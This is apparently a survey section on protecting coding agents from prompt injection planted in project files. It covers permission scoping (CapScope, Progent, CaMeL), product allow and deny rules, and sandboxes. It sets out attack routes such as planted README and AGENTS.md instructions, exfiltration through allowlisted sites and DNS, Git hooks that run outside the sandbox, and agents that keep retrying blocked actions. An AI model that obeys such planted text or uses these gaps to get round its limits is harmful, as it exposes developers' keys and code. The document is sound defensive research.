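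Two projects can have the same README and the same test command even if one contains a test that steals keys. A reviewer who sees only the README and the command can't tell the projects apart, so any rule based on them that blocks the malicious project also blocks the honest one. A tool that blocked every test run would be useless to developers. Reading the test file may reveal the malicious code, but an attacker can respond by moving that code into a package, or onto a server that supplies it only when the test runs.

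A trusted package that someone corrupted an hour ago, like the Ultralytics release, is even harder to stop. The model, the user and the classifier could each check it properly and still let it run, with whatever access the agent's commands have on that machine.

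## What do narrower permissions prevent?

Narrower permissions stop an agent from taking actions its job doesn't need, even when planted text has misled the model and nobody has recognised the attack. An agent that only has to fix a date calculation has no reason to edit the login code, so the harness can block that edit however reasonable it seems. The actions still allowed can do harm, though, and they often include running tests and installing packages.

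Permission scoping means limiting an agent to what its current task requires. If the harness sets the limits before the agent reads any of the project, instructions in a README can't expand them. Limits set later may reflect what the attacker wrote.

### How CapScope sets and checks permissions

CapScope is a permission layer that Bouras and colleagues built for Pi, an open-source coding agent. It replaces ambient authority with a list of capabilities. Each capability, written Cap[e, φ], combines an action type e with a scope test φ. The action types are reading a file, writing a file and running a command. The scope test accepts or rejects a proposed action based on details such as its file path. For example, a Write capability for the src folder lets an agent change any file in that folder and nothing outside it.

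The harness keeps these lists outside the model's context, where the model can't edit them. It uses them in three steps:

1. **Setting.** Before the agent opens any file, a language model receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. It predicts which files and commands the whole job will need. Ordinary program code checks the prediction and freezes it as a ceiling for the task.
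2. **Narrowing.** A main agent, the orchestrator, hands parts of the job to sub-agents and requests permissions for each. The harness drops any request that the ceiling doesn't cover. A new capability φ′ passes only if some capability φ of the same type accepts everything that φ′ accepts. Permission for all of src can therefore shrink to the single file src/parser.py, but never the reverse.
3. **Checking.** When an agent proposes a tool call, the harness looks for a matching capability on that agent's own list. If it finds none, it blocks the call and tells the model.

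The permission check follows symbolic links and checks a file's real location, which the GhostApproval attacks showed some products were failing to do. It also splits a compound command and checks each part, so permission to run the tests doesn't cover a second command added at the end. A user can grant an extra capability during the task, but the model can't approve its own request.

### The false notice about a signing key

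Separate lists can help against the attack described earlier, in which a test prints a false notice about a new signing key. The developer asked for a fix to failing tests in the login code. One sub-agent, the runner, runs the tests, and another, the patcher, edits the source. CapScope lets the runner read the test folder and start the test program, but not write files.

| What the runner proposes | One fixed policy for every task | One policy made for this task | CapScope |
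|---|---|---|---|
| Read the test file | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Run the tests, which print the notice | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Put the attacker's key in the source file | Allowed, because no rule forbids editing ordinary source files | Allowed, because the repair requires source edits | Blocked, because the runner can't write |

If the agents share one policy, it has to allow source edits so the patcher can do its job, and the runner gets the same permission. Separate permission lists can deny the runner source edits. The runner can still pass the notice on to the orchestrator, but the attacker would then need the orchestrator to accept it too and send the edit to the patcher.

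The example makes the defence look stronger than it is. The notice appears only because the attacker's test code is already running, and that code could change the source file directly. CapScope checks the calls an agent makes, but not what a program does once it has started. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that an allowed test command runs the project's code and say that a sandbox is still necessary. CapScope gives more protection when the attacker controls only text, such as a README or a code comment.

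### What the CapScope tests found

The evaluation used five small Python projects, each with one bug and a failing test suite. Bouras and colleagues planted an instruction in one of five places: the README, AGENTS.md, a skill, a source comment or the test output. The instruction was to run a utility in the project or write to a project file. Both actions looked plausible, but neither was needed to fix any of the bugs. The evaluation didn't include the signing-key attack, which was only an illustration.

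The researchers ran every combination three times under each of four kinds of permission, for 300 runs, all with the model Qwen3.5-flash. An attack counted as successful if it left its marker on the disk.

| Permissions | Injected action ran | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| One fixed policy for every task | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
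| One policy made for each task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

Under CapScope, the model still proposed the injected action in 34 of the 75 runs, but the harness allowed it in only three. This is good evidence that the limits work even when the model is fooled.

The fixed policy made almost no difference because it blocked familiar dangers, such as access to password files and commands that delete everything, and the planted instructions used none of them. The result is therefore little evidence of how well such a policy blocks the actions it names.

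Bouras and colleagues say the count fell from 33 runs to 3 because each agent had its own list, but that may be only part of the reason. The policies made for each task allowed the injected actions in 33 runs, even though no repair needed them. Those policies were probably too broad, perhaps permitting a whole folder when one file was enough. A narrower shared policy might have stopped some of the same attacks.

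All three attacks that got through CapScope came from AGENTS.md, and in each case the task's ceiling already allowed the attacker's action. The paper gives two ways such an attack can get through. A sub-agent may receive a wider permission than its part of the job needs, such as a folder instead of a file. Or the planted text may influence how the orchestrator describes the sub-agent's job, so that the sub-agent receives the permission the attacker wants. The paper doesn't say which happened in each run.

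The second explanation fits AGENTS.md, because the orchestrator reads that file and then writes the sub-agents' jobs. But the orchestrator normally reads the README and skills too, and no attack from those succeeded under CapScope. The attacks in AGENTS.md may have been more persuasive. Under the shared policy made for each task, they worked in 11 of 15 runs, while attacks in each of the other places worked in 4 to 7. The zeros for those other places under CapScope are also uncertain, because with only 15 runs per place, an attack that works nearly a fifth of the time could still fail every time by chance.

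### The cost of a wrong estimate

CapScope completed four fewer repairs than the agent with no limits, a difference small enough to be chance. Its seven failures had three causes:

- In two runs, the first estimate left out permission to edit the source, so the patcher couldn't make the repair.
- In two others, the runner found the right edit but couldn't make it, and the orchestrator never passed it to the patcher.
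- In the remaining three, the tests passed but the session ran out of time.

With limits, the average run took more than twice as long, partly because the model retried the injected action in 27 of the 34 runs where it proposed it. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, saw similar behaviour in 12 coding agents under typical company restrictions, such as read-only files and limited network access. Blocked agents tended to carry on until they timed out or produced a wrong answer. A developer at the keyboard could end the retries by refusing once, but Bouras and colleagues had switched off user approval and didn't measure this.

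The permissions needed for five one-bug repairs are also easy to predict. The model predicting them could make many more mistakes when the task is a large reorganisation of code or a change of dependencies.

### What an allowed action can still do

CapScope's command check ignores redirection, the shell feature that sends a command's output into a file. In the signing-key example, the runner might overwrite the source file with the output of a permitted command, despite having no permission to write. Bouras and colleagues leave this to the sandbox. Claude Code instead checks the target of a redirection as if the agent were editing that file directly.

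The limits on reading are even looser. An agent can use search commands to look outside the folders it is allowed to read, and if it has permission to read one file and write another, it can copy data between them. CapScope doesn't claim to keep data confidential.

An attacker may also be able to influence the first estimate. The model that makes the estimate receives the project's file names, and Lee and colleagues found that a file name can carry an attacker's message into a prompt. Bouras and colleagues did not test this attack. If it worked, the harness would set a fixed ceiling that included the attacker's permission along with the legitimate ones.

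None of the five tasks involved installing anything, although agents need the README most when setting up a project. For the request "set up this project", the estimate has to allow some install command before anyone has read what the project requires. CapScope checks whether a command begins with the permitted one, so permitting `pip install` would allow any package or index named in a poisoned README. Permitting only the project's own package list wouldn't help if the attacker wrote that list, so something else, such as the pre-install check, would have to judge the packages.

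### Three other ways to limit an agent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) fixes the steps of the task and controls where untrusted data can go. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits which risky abilities an agent may combine in one session.

| Approach | Can the limits widen during the task? | Tests on coding work |
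|---|---|---|
| CapScope | Only with the user's approval | Five small Python repairs |
| Progent | Yes, with approval, which can be automatic | None; a coding agent took part but did office tasks |
| CaMeL | Untrusted text can't add steps to the plan | None; its tests used web and email agents |
| Rule of Two | A session can move between permitted combinations | None; it is a design rule |

### Progent and permissions that change

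Progent starts from the same idea as CapScope but lets the permissions change as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list that a colleague emailed. At first, the agent may only search for that email. The list requires reading other emails and posting a summary on Slack, so a language model proposes adding the tools for both. One of the other emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

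Progent treats the two directions of change differently. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the current policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A new policy is narrower if every call it allows was already allowed. A solver, a program that can prove such statements, checks this. Limiting Slack messages to one named recipient passes automatically, but adding the Slack tool needs approval, as would adding a tool that forwards the inbox. Even if a planted email misleads the model that writes the policies, the model can't widen them without approval.

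Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. But Shi and colleagues had set Progent to approve every expansion of the policy, to imitate a careless user. Its guarantee therefore didn't apply, and the low rates depended on the model writing good policies. This made the test harder in one respect, but the results don't show what happens when an attack causes the model to write a policy that allows it. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

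*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that planted text may cause Progent's update step to relax its own limits. The check on expansions answers this objection only if a person or a fixed rule will reject unsafe ones. Only 6% of policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval, so a reviewer would have been less likely to stop paying attention. A setup job could need more approvals, since each command in an unfamiliar README might require a new permission. The approver would then have the same problem as with an ordinary approval prompt.

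Progent's rules can check the arguments of a call, so a company could in principle restrict installations to one package index, but Shi and colleagues didn't test this. They connected Progent to OpenHands, the coding agent from the PoisonedSkills tests, but gave the agent AgentDojo's office tasks. They also used a version of Progent that can't control an agent's built-in tools, and a coding agent's terminal is often one of them.

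### CaMeL and a plan fixed in advance

CaMeL, as described in *CaMeLoT* (2026), separates planning from reading untrusted material. One model receives only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. A second model reads the untrusted material but has no tools and can only return values such as a date or an address. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its origin. Before each tool call, it applies rules about how values with those labels may be used.

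Planted text can therefore change a value but can't add a step. If the plan is to email a report to an address found in a document, the attacker may be able to substitute their own address. A rule against sending private data to an address from an untrusted document would stop that email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an ordinary sandbox couldn't distinguish it from a legitimate one, because once the sandbox permits email, an attacker can send secrets in a plausible-looking message.

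This works less well when the user wants the agent to follow a document. For a setup job, the plan would have to be something like "find the install command in the README and run it", which makes the command an untrusted value. Blocking it prevents the installation, but allowing it lets the attacker choose what runs.

A plan with prepared alternatives might help. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a desktop. Its planner writes a branching program before it receives the first screenshot. A coding version could prepare steps for common kinds of project, so that a README could influence which steps ran but couldn't add new ones. This version would probably fail on projects with unusual setup steps.

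*Twin Agent* (2026) applies this kind of separation to coding. It uses two agents, one whose proposed commands never run and a "Safe Agent" whose commands do. Its test uses real GitHub bug reports with planted instructions to write or delete a file. But both agents receive the output of the commands, so text planted in a project file could still reach the Safe Agent if a command printed it.

### The Rule of Two

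Meta names three properties that are dangerous together: reading untrusted input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate externally. An agent running without human supervision should have at most two of them in a session.

Meta's coding example is an agent that works on a company's internal systems. It has to access and change those systems, so the developers keep out untrusted input by filtering everything it reads by author. This suits a company whose agents work only on its own code. An agent setting up a stranger's project has to read untrusted text and run commands, so under Meta's rule it can't have access to anything private or sensitive.

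Removing a coding agent's access to sensitive systems and data may not be enough, because an agent without any passwords can still plant a backdoor in the source code. Meta suggests that an attack on an agent with no sensitive access has "no meaningful impact", but this is true only if developers also treat the agent's code as untrusted. Meta's rule is useful for choosing a design, but Meta reports no tests of it.

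### Allow and deny rules in current products

Most developers already have a simpler form of permission scoping. In Claude Code, they can write rules that deny an action, require the user's approval for it or allow it. Anthropic explains that the harness checks the rules in that order and stops at the first match, so a narrow allow rule can't create an exception to a broad deny rule. The harness enforces these rules regardless of the model's output.

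Claude Code does not enforce security rules written in CLAUDE.md, which are only text for the model to follow. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared 870 written security rules with Claude Code's built-in controls. It recorded 144 matches, 136 of them with permission rules. Developers could make those written rules binding by moving them into the settings.

A deny rule for a command compares text, so it may miss a denied program when the agent starts it by its full path or from inside another shell. Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". Claude Code's rules against reading a file cover its file tools and familiar commands for printing a file, which would probably have stopped the trick that worked on Antigravity, but they don't cover a Python script that opens the file itself.

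Deny lists are still popular. *One Goal, Many Commands* (2026), a study of how easily other commands can achieve what a deny list forbids, found such lists for Claude Code in 24,453 GitHub repositories. An allow list is safer when its author forgets something, because the agent asks the user before running an unlisted command. But allow list entries are often broad. A sample list in Cursor's *permissions.json reference* allows every npm command, including the one that installs any package.

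The products also differ in how they treat rules that come with a project, which matters when a stranger wrote the project.

| Product | What the rules decide | Rules supplied by the project |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Whether an action runs, needs approval or fails | Deny and ask rules apply at once; allow rules wait until the user trusts the folder |
| Codex | Which commands may run outside the sandbox | They load only if the user trusts the project |
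| Cursor | Which commands and MCP tools run without approval | They add to the user's own list |

According to OpenAI's *Rules*, when Codex can safely split a compound command into parts, it applies the strictest rule that any part matches. If the line uses more complex shell features, Codex checks it as a single command, so a rule that allows one harmless part can't approve the whole line.

Cursor's arrangement is riskiest for someone who opens an unfamiliar project, because the project can include its own list of commands that run without approval. The reference mentions no step in which the user must first trust that list, although a team's administrator can override the list. Cursor calls the lists a convenience and "not a security guarantee".

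A project may have good reasons to request permissions, such as a build that needs a particular tool. *Aletheia* (2026) tests whether a coding task needs the permissions that a repository's rules request, using both malicious and honest rules. A check like this could catch a request unrelated to the task, but an attacker can still misuse a permission that the task does need.

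## What does a sandbox prevent, and what does it leave open?

A sandbox limits what an attacker's code can read, change and connect to, but it doesn't stop an agent from running that code. The limits apply even to a corrupted package that every earlier check has let through. However, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot both leave the sandbox off by default on the developer's own machine.

### What a sandbox can limit

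Permission rules, including CapScope's, can't control what a setup script does once it is running. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* therefore recommends operating-system limits, which cover every program a command starts. *Sandboxing*, from the code editor Zed, likewise calls tool permissions "of limited use" when an agent runs a complicated script.

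A sandbox can set four kinds of limit:

- **File writes.** Commands can usually change only the project folder and a temporary folder, so an attacker's program can't add itself to the terminal's startup script.
- **File reads.** The sandbox can hide folders, such as the one with the developer's SSH keys. It often has to leave some files outside the project readable, because the developer's tools depend on them.
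- **Network access.** Commands have no direct connection to the internet. A proxy outside the sandbox passes on their requests, but only to sites on an allowlist.
- **Credentials.** The sandbox can block a key file, remove a key from the command's environment, or replace the key with a placeholder.

A placeholder lets a command log in to a service without holding the real key. The command puts the placeholder in its request, and the proxy swaps in the real key if the request is going to a site the user has chosen for that key. An attacker who steals the placeholder can't use it from another computer. But during the session, a malicious program inside the sandbox can still send its own requests to the chosen site, and the proxy will add the real key to those too.

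The cloud version of Claude Code narrows that gap. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the real Git credentials stay outside the sandbox, and the proxy checks each Git request before adding the credentials, for example to confirm that the agent is pushing only to the branch set for the session.

### Operating-system rules, containers and virtual machines

The lightest sandboxes use rules built into the operating system. On macOS, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor use Apple's Seatbelt. On Linux, Claude Code, Codex and Copilot use bubblewrap. When a sandboxed program tries to open a forbidden file, the operating system blocks it, regardless of how the program started.

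A container gives a program its own files and network connection, but it normally shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own kernel. NVIDIA recommends virtual machines because an attacker who can run any code in a sandbox that shares the host's kernel can also attack that kernel. It says virtual machines often add only a modest delay compared with the time spent waiting for the model, but gives no measurements.

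These methods can be combined. Anthropic suggests running Claude Code's command sandbox inside a container or virtual machine, so an attacker would have to get through both.

A container doesn't protect what the developer puts inside it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that if Codex has full access inside a development container, a malicious project can steal anything there, including Codex's own credentials. Sandboxes can also have flaws, and vendors found and patched some in 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that failures led Anthropic to revise its designs.

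### Why limits on files and the network need each other

If a sandbox limits only file writes, an attacker's program can read an SSH key and send it to the attacker. If the sandbox limits only network access, the program can change a file that runs later outside the sandbox, such as the terminal's startup script. The next time the developer opens a terminal, the attacker's code runs with unrestricted network access.

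Anthropic made this argument when it introduced Claude Code's sandbox in October 2025. It also overstated the protection, claiming that the sandbox "fully isolated" even a successful prompt injection, so a compromised agent couldn't steal SSH keys. Anthropic's current documentation says the sandbox "is not a complete isolation boundary". By default, sandboxed commands can read almost the whole disk, including credential files, so only the network limit stops a compromised agent from sending a key off the machine.

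### The defaults in four products

The table draws on Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation, Cursor's *Run Modes*, and GitHub's *Using local sandboxing*, *Configuring local sandbox settings* and cloud firewall page. The dates matter because vendors often change these settings, and the Codex entries are the oldest.

| Product | As of | On by default? | Files that commands can use | Network | What a user can switch off |
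|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 21 October 2026 | No | Write: project and temporary folders. Read: almost the whole disk | Closed until the user or classifier approves a site | The whole sandbox or its file limits; single commands can run outside it |
| Codex on the user's machine | 7 June 2026 | Yes | Write: project and temporary folders | Closed | The network block or the whole sandbox |
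| Codex cloud | 7 June 2026 | Yes, in OpenAI's containers | None on the user's machine | Open during setup, closed while the agent works | The network block |
| Cursor | 24 November 2026 | Yes, in the recommended mode | Write: project and temporary folders. Read: files outside the project too | Open to a built-in list of package and code sites | The network limits or the whole sandbox |
| Copilot's terminal agent | 24–25 November 2026 | No | Write: working folder, temporary folders, Git data and some caches. Read: the rest of the repository and selected system and tool files | Open | The whole sandbox; single commands can run outside it |
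| Copilot's cloud agent | 25 August 2026 | Yes, a firewall | None on the user's machine | Open to GitHub and a list of package sites | The firewall |

Copilot's local sandbox, which GitHub (2026) released as a public preview on 2 June, is unusual both in hiding most of the user's home folder and in allowing internet access. A sandboxed program can't normally read the developer's SSH keys, but the default settings let it read the tokens that package managers store. A malicious package could therefore send those tokens to its author, and a worm like SANDWORM_MODE could use one to infect other packages.

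Claude Code's sandbox can also be off when the user thinks it is on. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox, though a setting makes it stop instead. The Copilot app is safer in this respect because a command fails if the computer can't enforce the requested limits.

All four products also let the agent run a blocked command outside the sandbox, normally only after the user or a second model approves it. But if the user has turned off all of Claude Code's permission prompts, the agent can retry the command outside the sandbox without approval. A stricter setting disables these retries.

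### One setup script in four arrangements

Suppose a developer asks an agent to set up an unfamiliar project. The README includes an instruction to run a script that downloads a program from the attacker's server and starts it, much as in the 0DIN chain. The developer's machine holds an SSH key, a cloud key and several other projects. In the second and third arrangements, the sandbox leaves the whole disk readable. In the third, the allowlist contains only the public package index.

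| Arrangement | Does the program run? | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| No sandbox | Yes | Both keys, control of the developer's account, and changes to any project or startup file |
| Writes limited to the project | Yes | Both keys and a connection to the machine while the program runs, but no changes outside the project |
| Writes and network limited | No, because the download fails | Nothing from this program, though the script can still alter the project |
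| Disposable machine with no secrets and an open network | Yes | A copy of the project, temporary use of the machine, and a chance to alter the code the developer takes back |

The second arrangement prevents the attacker from installing a lasting way back into the machine, but the attacker already has the developer's keys and may be able to use them to log in to other systems.

The third arrangement stops this script at the download. It would not stop the same program if the attacker had put it in a package on the permitted index. The program would then run and could read both keys, but it couldn't send them directly to the attacker's server. It would have to send them through a permitted site that the attacker could also use.

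The network limit also has to cover DNS. 0DIN's script got its commands from a DNS record, and the fake torchtriton package sent stolen data through DNS queries. In Claude Code's sandbox, commands can't contact a DNS server directly, and the proxy looks up a site only after checking its name against the allowlist. That would block both tricks unless the user had approved the attacker's domain. NVIDIA advises limiting DNS to trusted servers, but a trusted server may still pass on a query for the attacker's domain unless it filters by name.

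In the fourth arrangement, deleting the machine removes the attacker's program and any changes it made on it. The attacker may still have copied the source code, which matters if the project is private. Also limiting the machine's network access would make copying it harder. The machine must start without secrets, so a project whose tests need a database password may not work there.

Codex cloud comes close to the fourth arrangement. It removes secrets before the agent starts work, but the setup phase that runs first has access to both the secrets and the internet. If setup installs a compromised package, the package's install-time code could read the secrets and send them out. A developer can reduce this risk by giving the setup phase only the secrets it needs.

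There is little independent evidence of how well these products' sandboxes protect against poisoned documentation. Kao and colleagues' OpenDevin test, in which a connection was blocked, supports the case for network limits, but it was one test of a different agent.

### Data can leave through a permitted site

An allowlist limits which sites data can go to, but doesn't restrict what is sent to them. By default, Claude Code's proxy checks the name of the requested site without decrypting the traffic, so it can't distinguish a command that downloads a library from one that uploads a stolen key to the same site. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad site such as github.com can let data out, since an attacker can have an account there too. It also says that a program may be able to disguise its destination and reach a site outside the list.

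Wildcards, entries that permit every address ending in a certain name, make this worse. Cursor tells users of its cloud agents not to permit every Amazon storage address in a region, because an injected agent could then send data to anyone's storage. But the default allowlist for its local sandbox includes wildcards for Cloudflare's storage service and for Google's APIs, which include cloud storage, and these seem to carry the same risk.

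Approvals can also last too long. Claude Code lets a user approve a site for the rest of the session or for future sessions. If a developer approves a file-sharing site for future sessions during a legitimate installation, a poisoned project could use that site a month later without another prompt. NVIDIA recommends asking the user for approval every time an action goes beyond the sandbox's limits, which is safer but would add to approval fatigue.

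Allowlists can still help with untrusted package indexes, which the agents in Bagmar and Saraf's tests often missed. If the list contains only PyPI, an installer can't download from the attacker's index without a new approval. The approval prompt shows an unfamiliar site, a better clue for the user than a routine install command. But an attacker can avoid this prompt by publishing on PyPI.

### The altered project leaves the sandbox

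An agent needs to change the project to do its job, so every useful sandbox lets it write there. An attacker's program can write there too. It might add a malicious dependency to the package list, weaken a login check, or put harmful code in a test, all without breaking the sandbox's rules.

The harm can begin when the developer accepts the agent's work. If the developer runs the altered tests in an ordinary terminal, the attacker's code runs outside the sandbox with the developer's full permissions. The same thing happens when a colleague runs the tests on their own machine after the developer shares the change, for example by accepting a pull request like the one in NVIDIA's test of Codex.

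NVIDIA's sandboxing guidance explicitly excludes this problem and treats the output of AI tools as the user's responsibility. VS Code's documentation advises developers to inspect all changed files before accepting them, including files changed by terminal commands. That is good advice, but it again relies on a person who may not read carefully.

### Settings that act outside the sandbox

Some files in a project can start programs outside the sandbox or influence later sessions. NVIDIA therefore says agents should never be able to edit their own configuration files, even with the user's approval. The products follow this advice to different degrees. The table uses their published lists and Cursor's *sandbox.json reference*.

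| Product | Git hooks | Skills in the project |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Protected | Protected |
| Codex | Protected | Its `.agents` folder is protected if it already exists |
| Cursor | Protected | Commands can write to them |
| Copilot's terminal agent | Commands can write to the whole Git folder | No stated protection |

If a sandboxed program can plant a Git hook, the developer may later run that hook outside the sandbox just by committing changes. GitHub's documentation describes commands as having write access to everything in the Git folder and mentions no exception for hooks. If there is none, a user would have to block that folder in the settings to prevent this.

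Codex protects the `.agents` folder only if it already exists. CurXecute, a flaw in Cursor, similarly depended on creating a missing settings file. OpenAI's page doesn't cover what happens if a command creates the folder. On Linux, Claude Code prevents a command from creating any missing protected file by putting an empty, read-only file in its place while the command runs.

None of the published lists names the project's AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file. NVIDIA wants such files protected too, because an instruction planted in one can influence every later session. But developers may want their agents to update these files, so blocking changes would remove a useful feature.

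A stranger's project can also arrive with its own sandbox settings. In Claude Code, these settings can loosen the sandbox unless an administrator requires it. For example, they can list commands to run outside the sandbox, though those commands still go through the usual permission checks. In Cursor, the project can add sites to the user's network allowlist unless a team administrator has set one. Cursor protects this settings file from the agent's commands, but that doesn't help if the attacker included the file from the start.

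Finally, many sandboxes cover only shell commands. Claude Code's file and web tools follow permission rules instead, and its local MCP servers and start-up hooks run with the user's full access. Copilot's terminal agent, by contrast, runs MCP servers inside the sandbox by default. A command sandbox alone wouldn't have stopped PromptArmor's attack on Antigravity, because the stolen data left through the browser tool. VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* says that tools outside the sandbox need their own controls.

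### The cost to ordinary work

A strict sandbox interrupts work most often during setup, when the agent has to download packages. Codex's default settings require approval for a command that needs the network. Claude Code starts with no approved sites, so even an ordinary installation may trigger an approval request. Cursor avoids many of these interruptions with a long built-in list of approved sites, but every site on the list is a possible route for stolen data.

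Some tools don't work in the sandbox. Anthropic lists Docker as incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox, and most database drivers can't connect from inside it because they ignore the proxy. On macOS, Git can't connect to a remote repository over SSH. The user can let these commands run outside the sandbox, but each exception gives the command full access. Docker is a particularly risky exception because a project can supply its own Docker configuration, which the agent can also edit.

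The controls can also fail to work together. In a Cursor forum thread, *Auto-Run network access `sandbox.json + Defaults` seems to not be working*, a user complained in 2026 that Cursor asked for approval to contact a site on its default list of allowed sites. A reply confirmed the problem. The list controlled which connections worked inside the sandbox, but the agent had no information about its contents and requested general network access. Users who encounter faults like this learn to approve requests or switch the protection off.

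Vendors also present sandboxes as a way to reduce interruptions. Anthropic says sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. That is plausible because Claude Code can run most sandboxed commands without asking, but Anthropic doesn't report how many people or sessions the figure covers. The figure also doesn't measure whether the sandbox stopped more attacks. Fewer prompts might also reduce approval fatigue, but Anthropic's post includes no test of whether people read the remaining ones more carefully.

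A disposable machine avoids some of these trade-offs, because the agent can have wide access to a computer that holds nothing valuable. GitHub offers temporary Linux environments for Copilot, and NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* describes a separate virtual machine for each user, with a proxy that keeps real keys away from the agent. Someone has to prepare and maintain these machines and keep each project's secrets off them. This work is easiest to justify for unfamiliar projects, because a project rarely needs the developer's keys while the developer is still deciding whether to use it.
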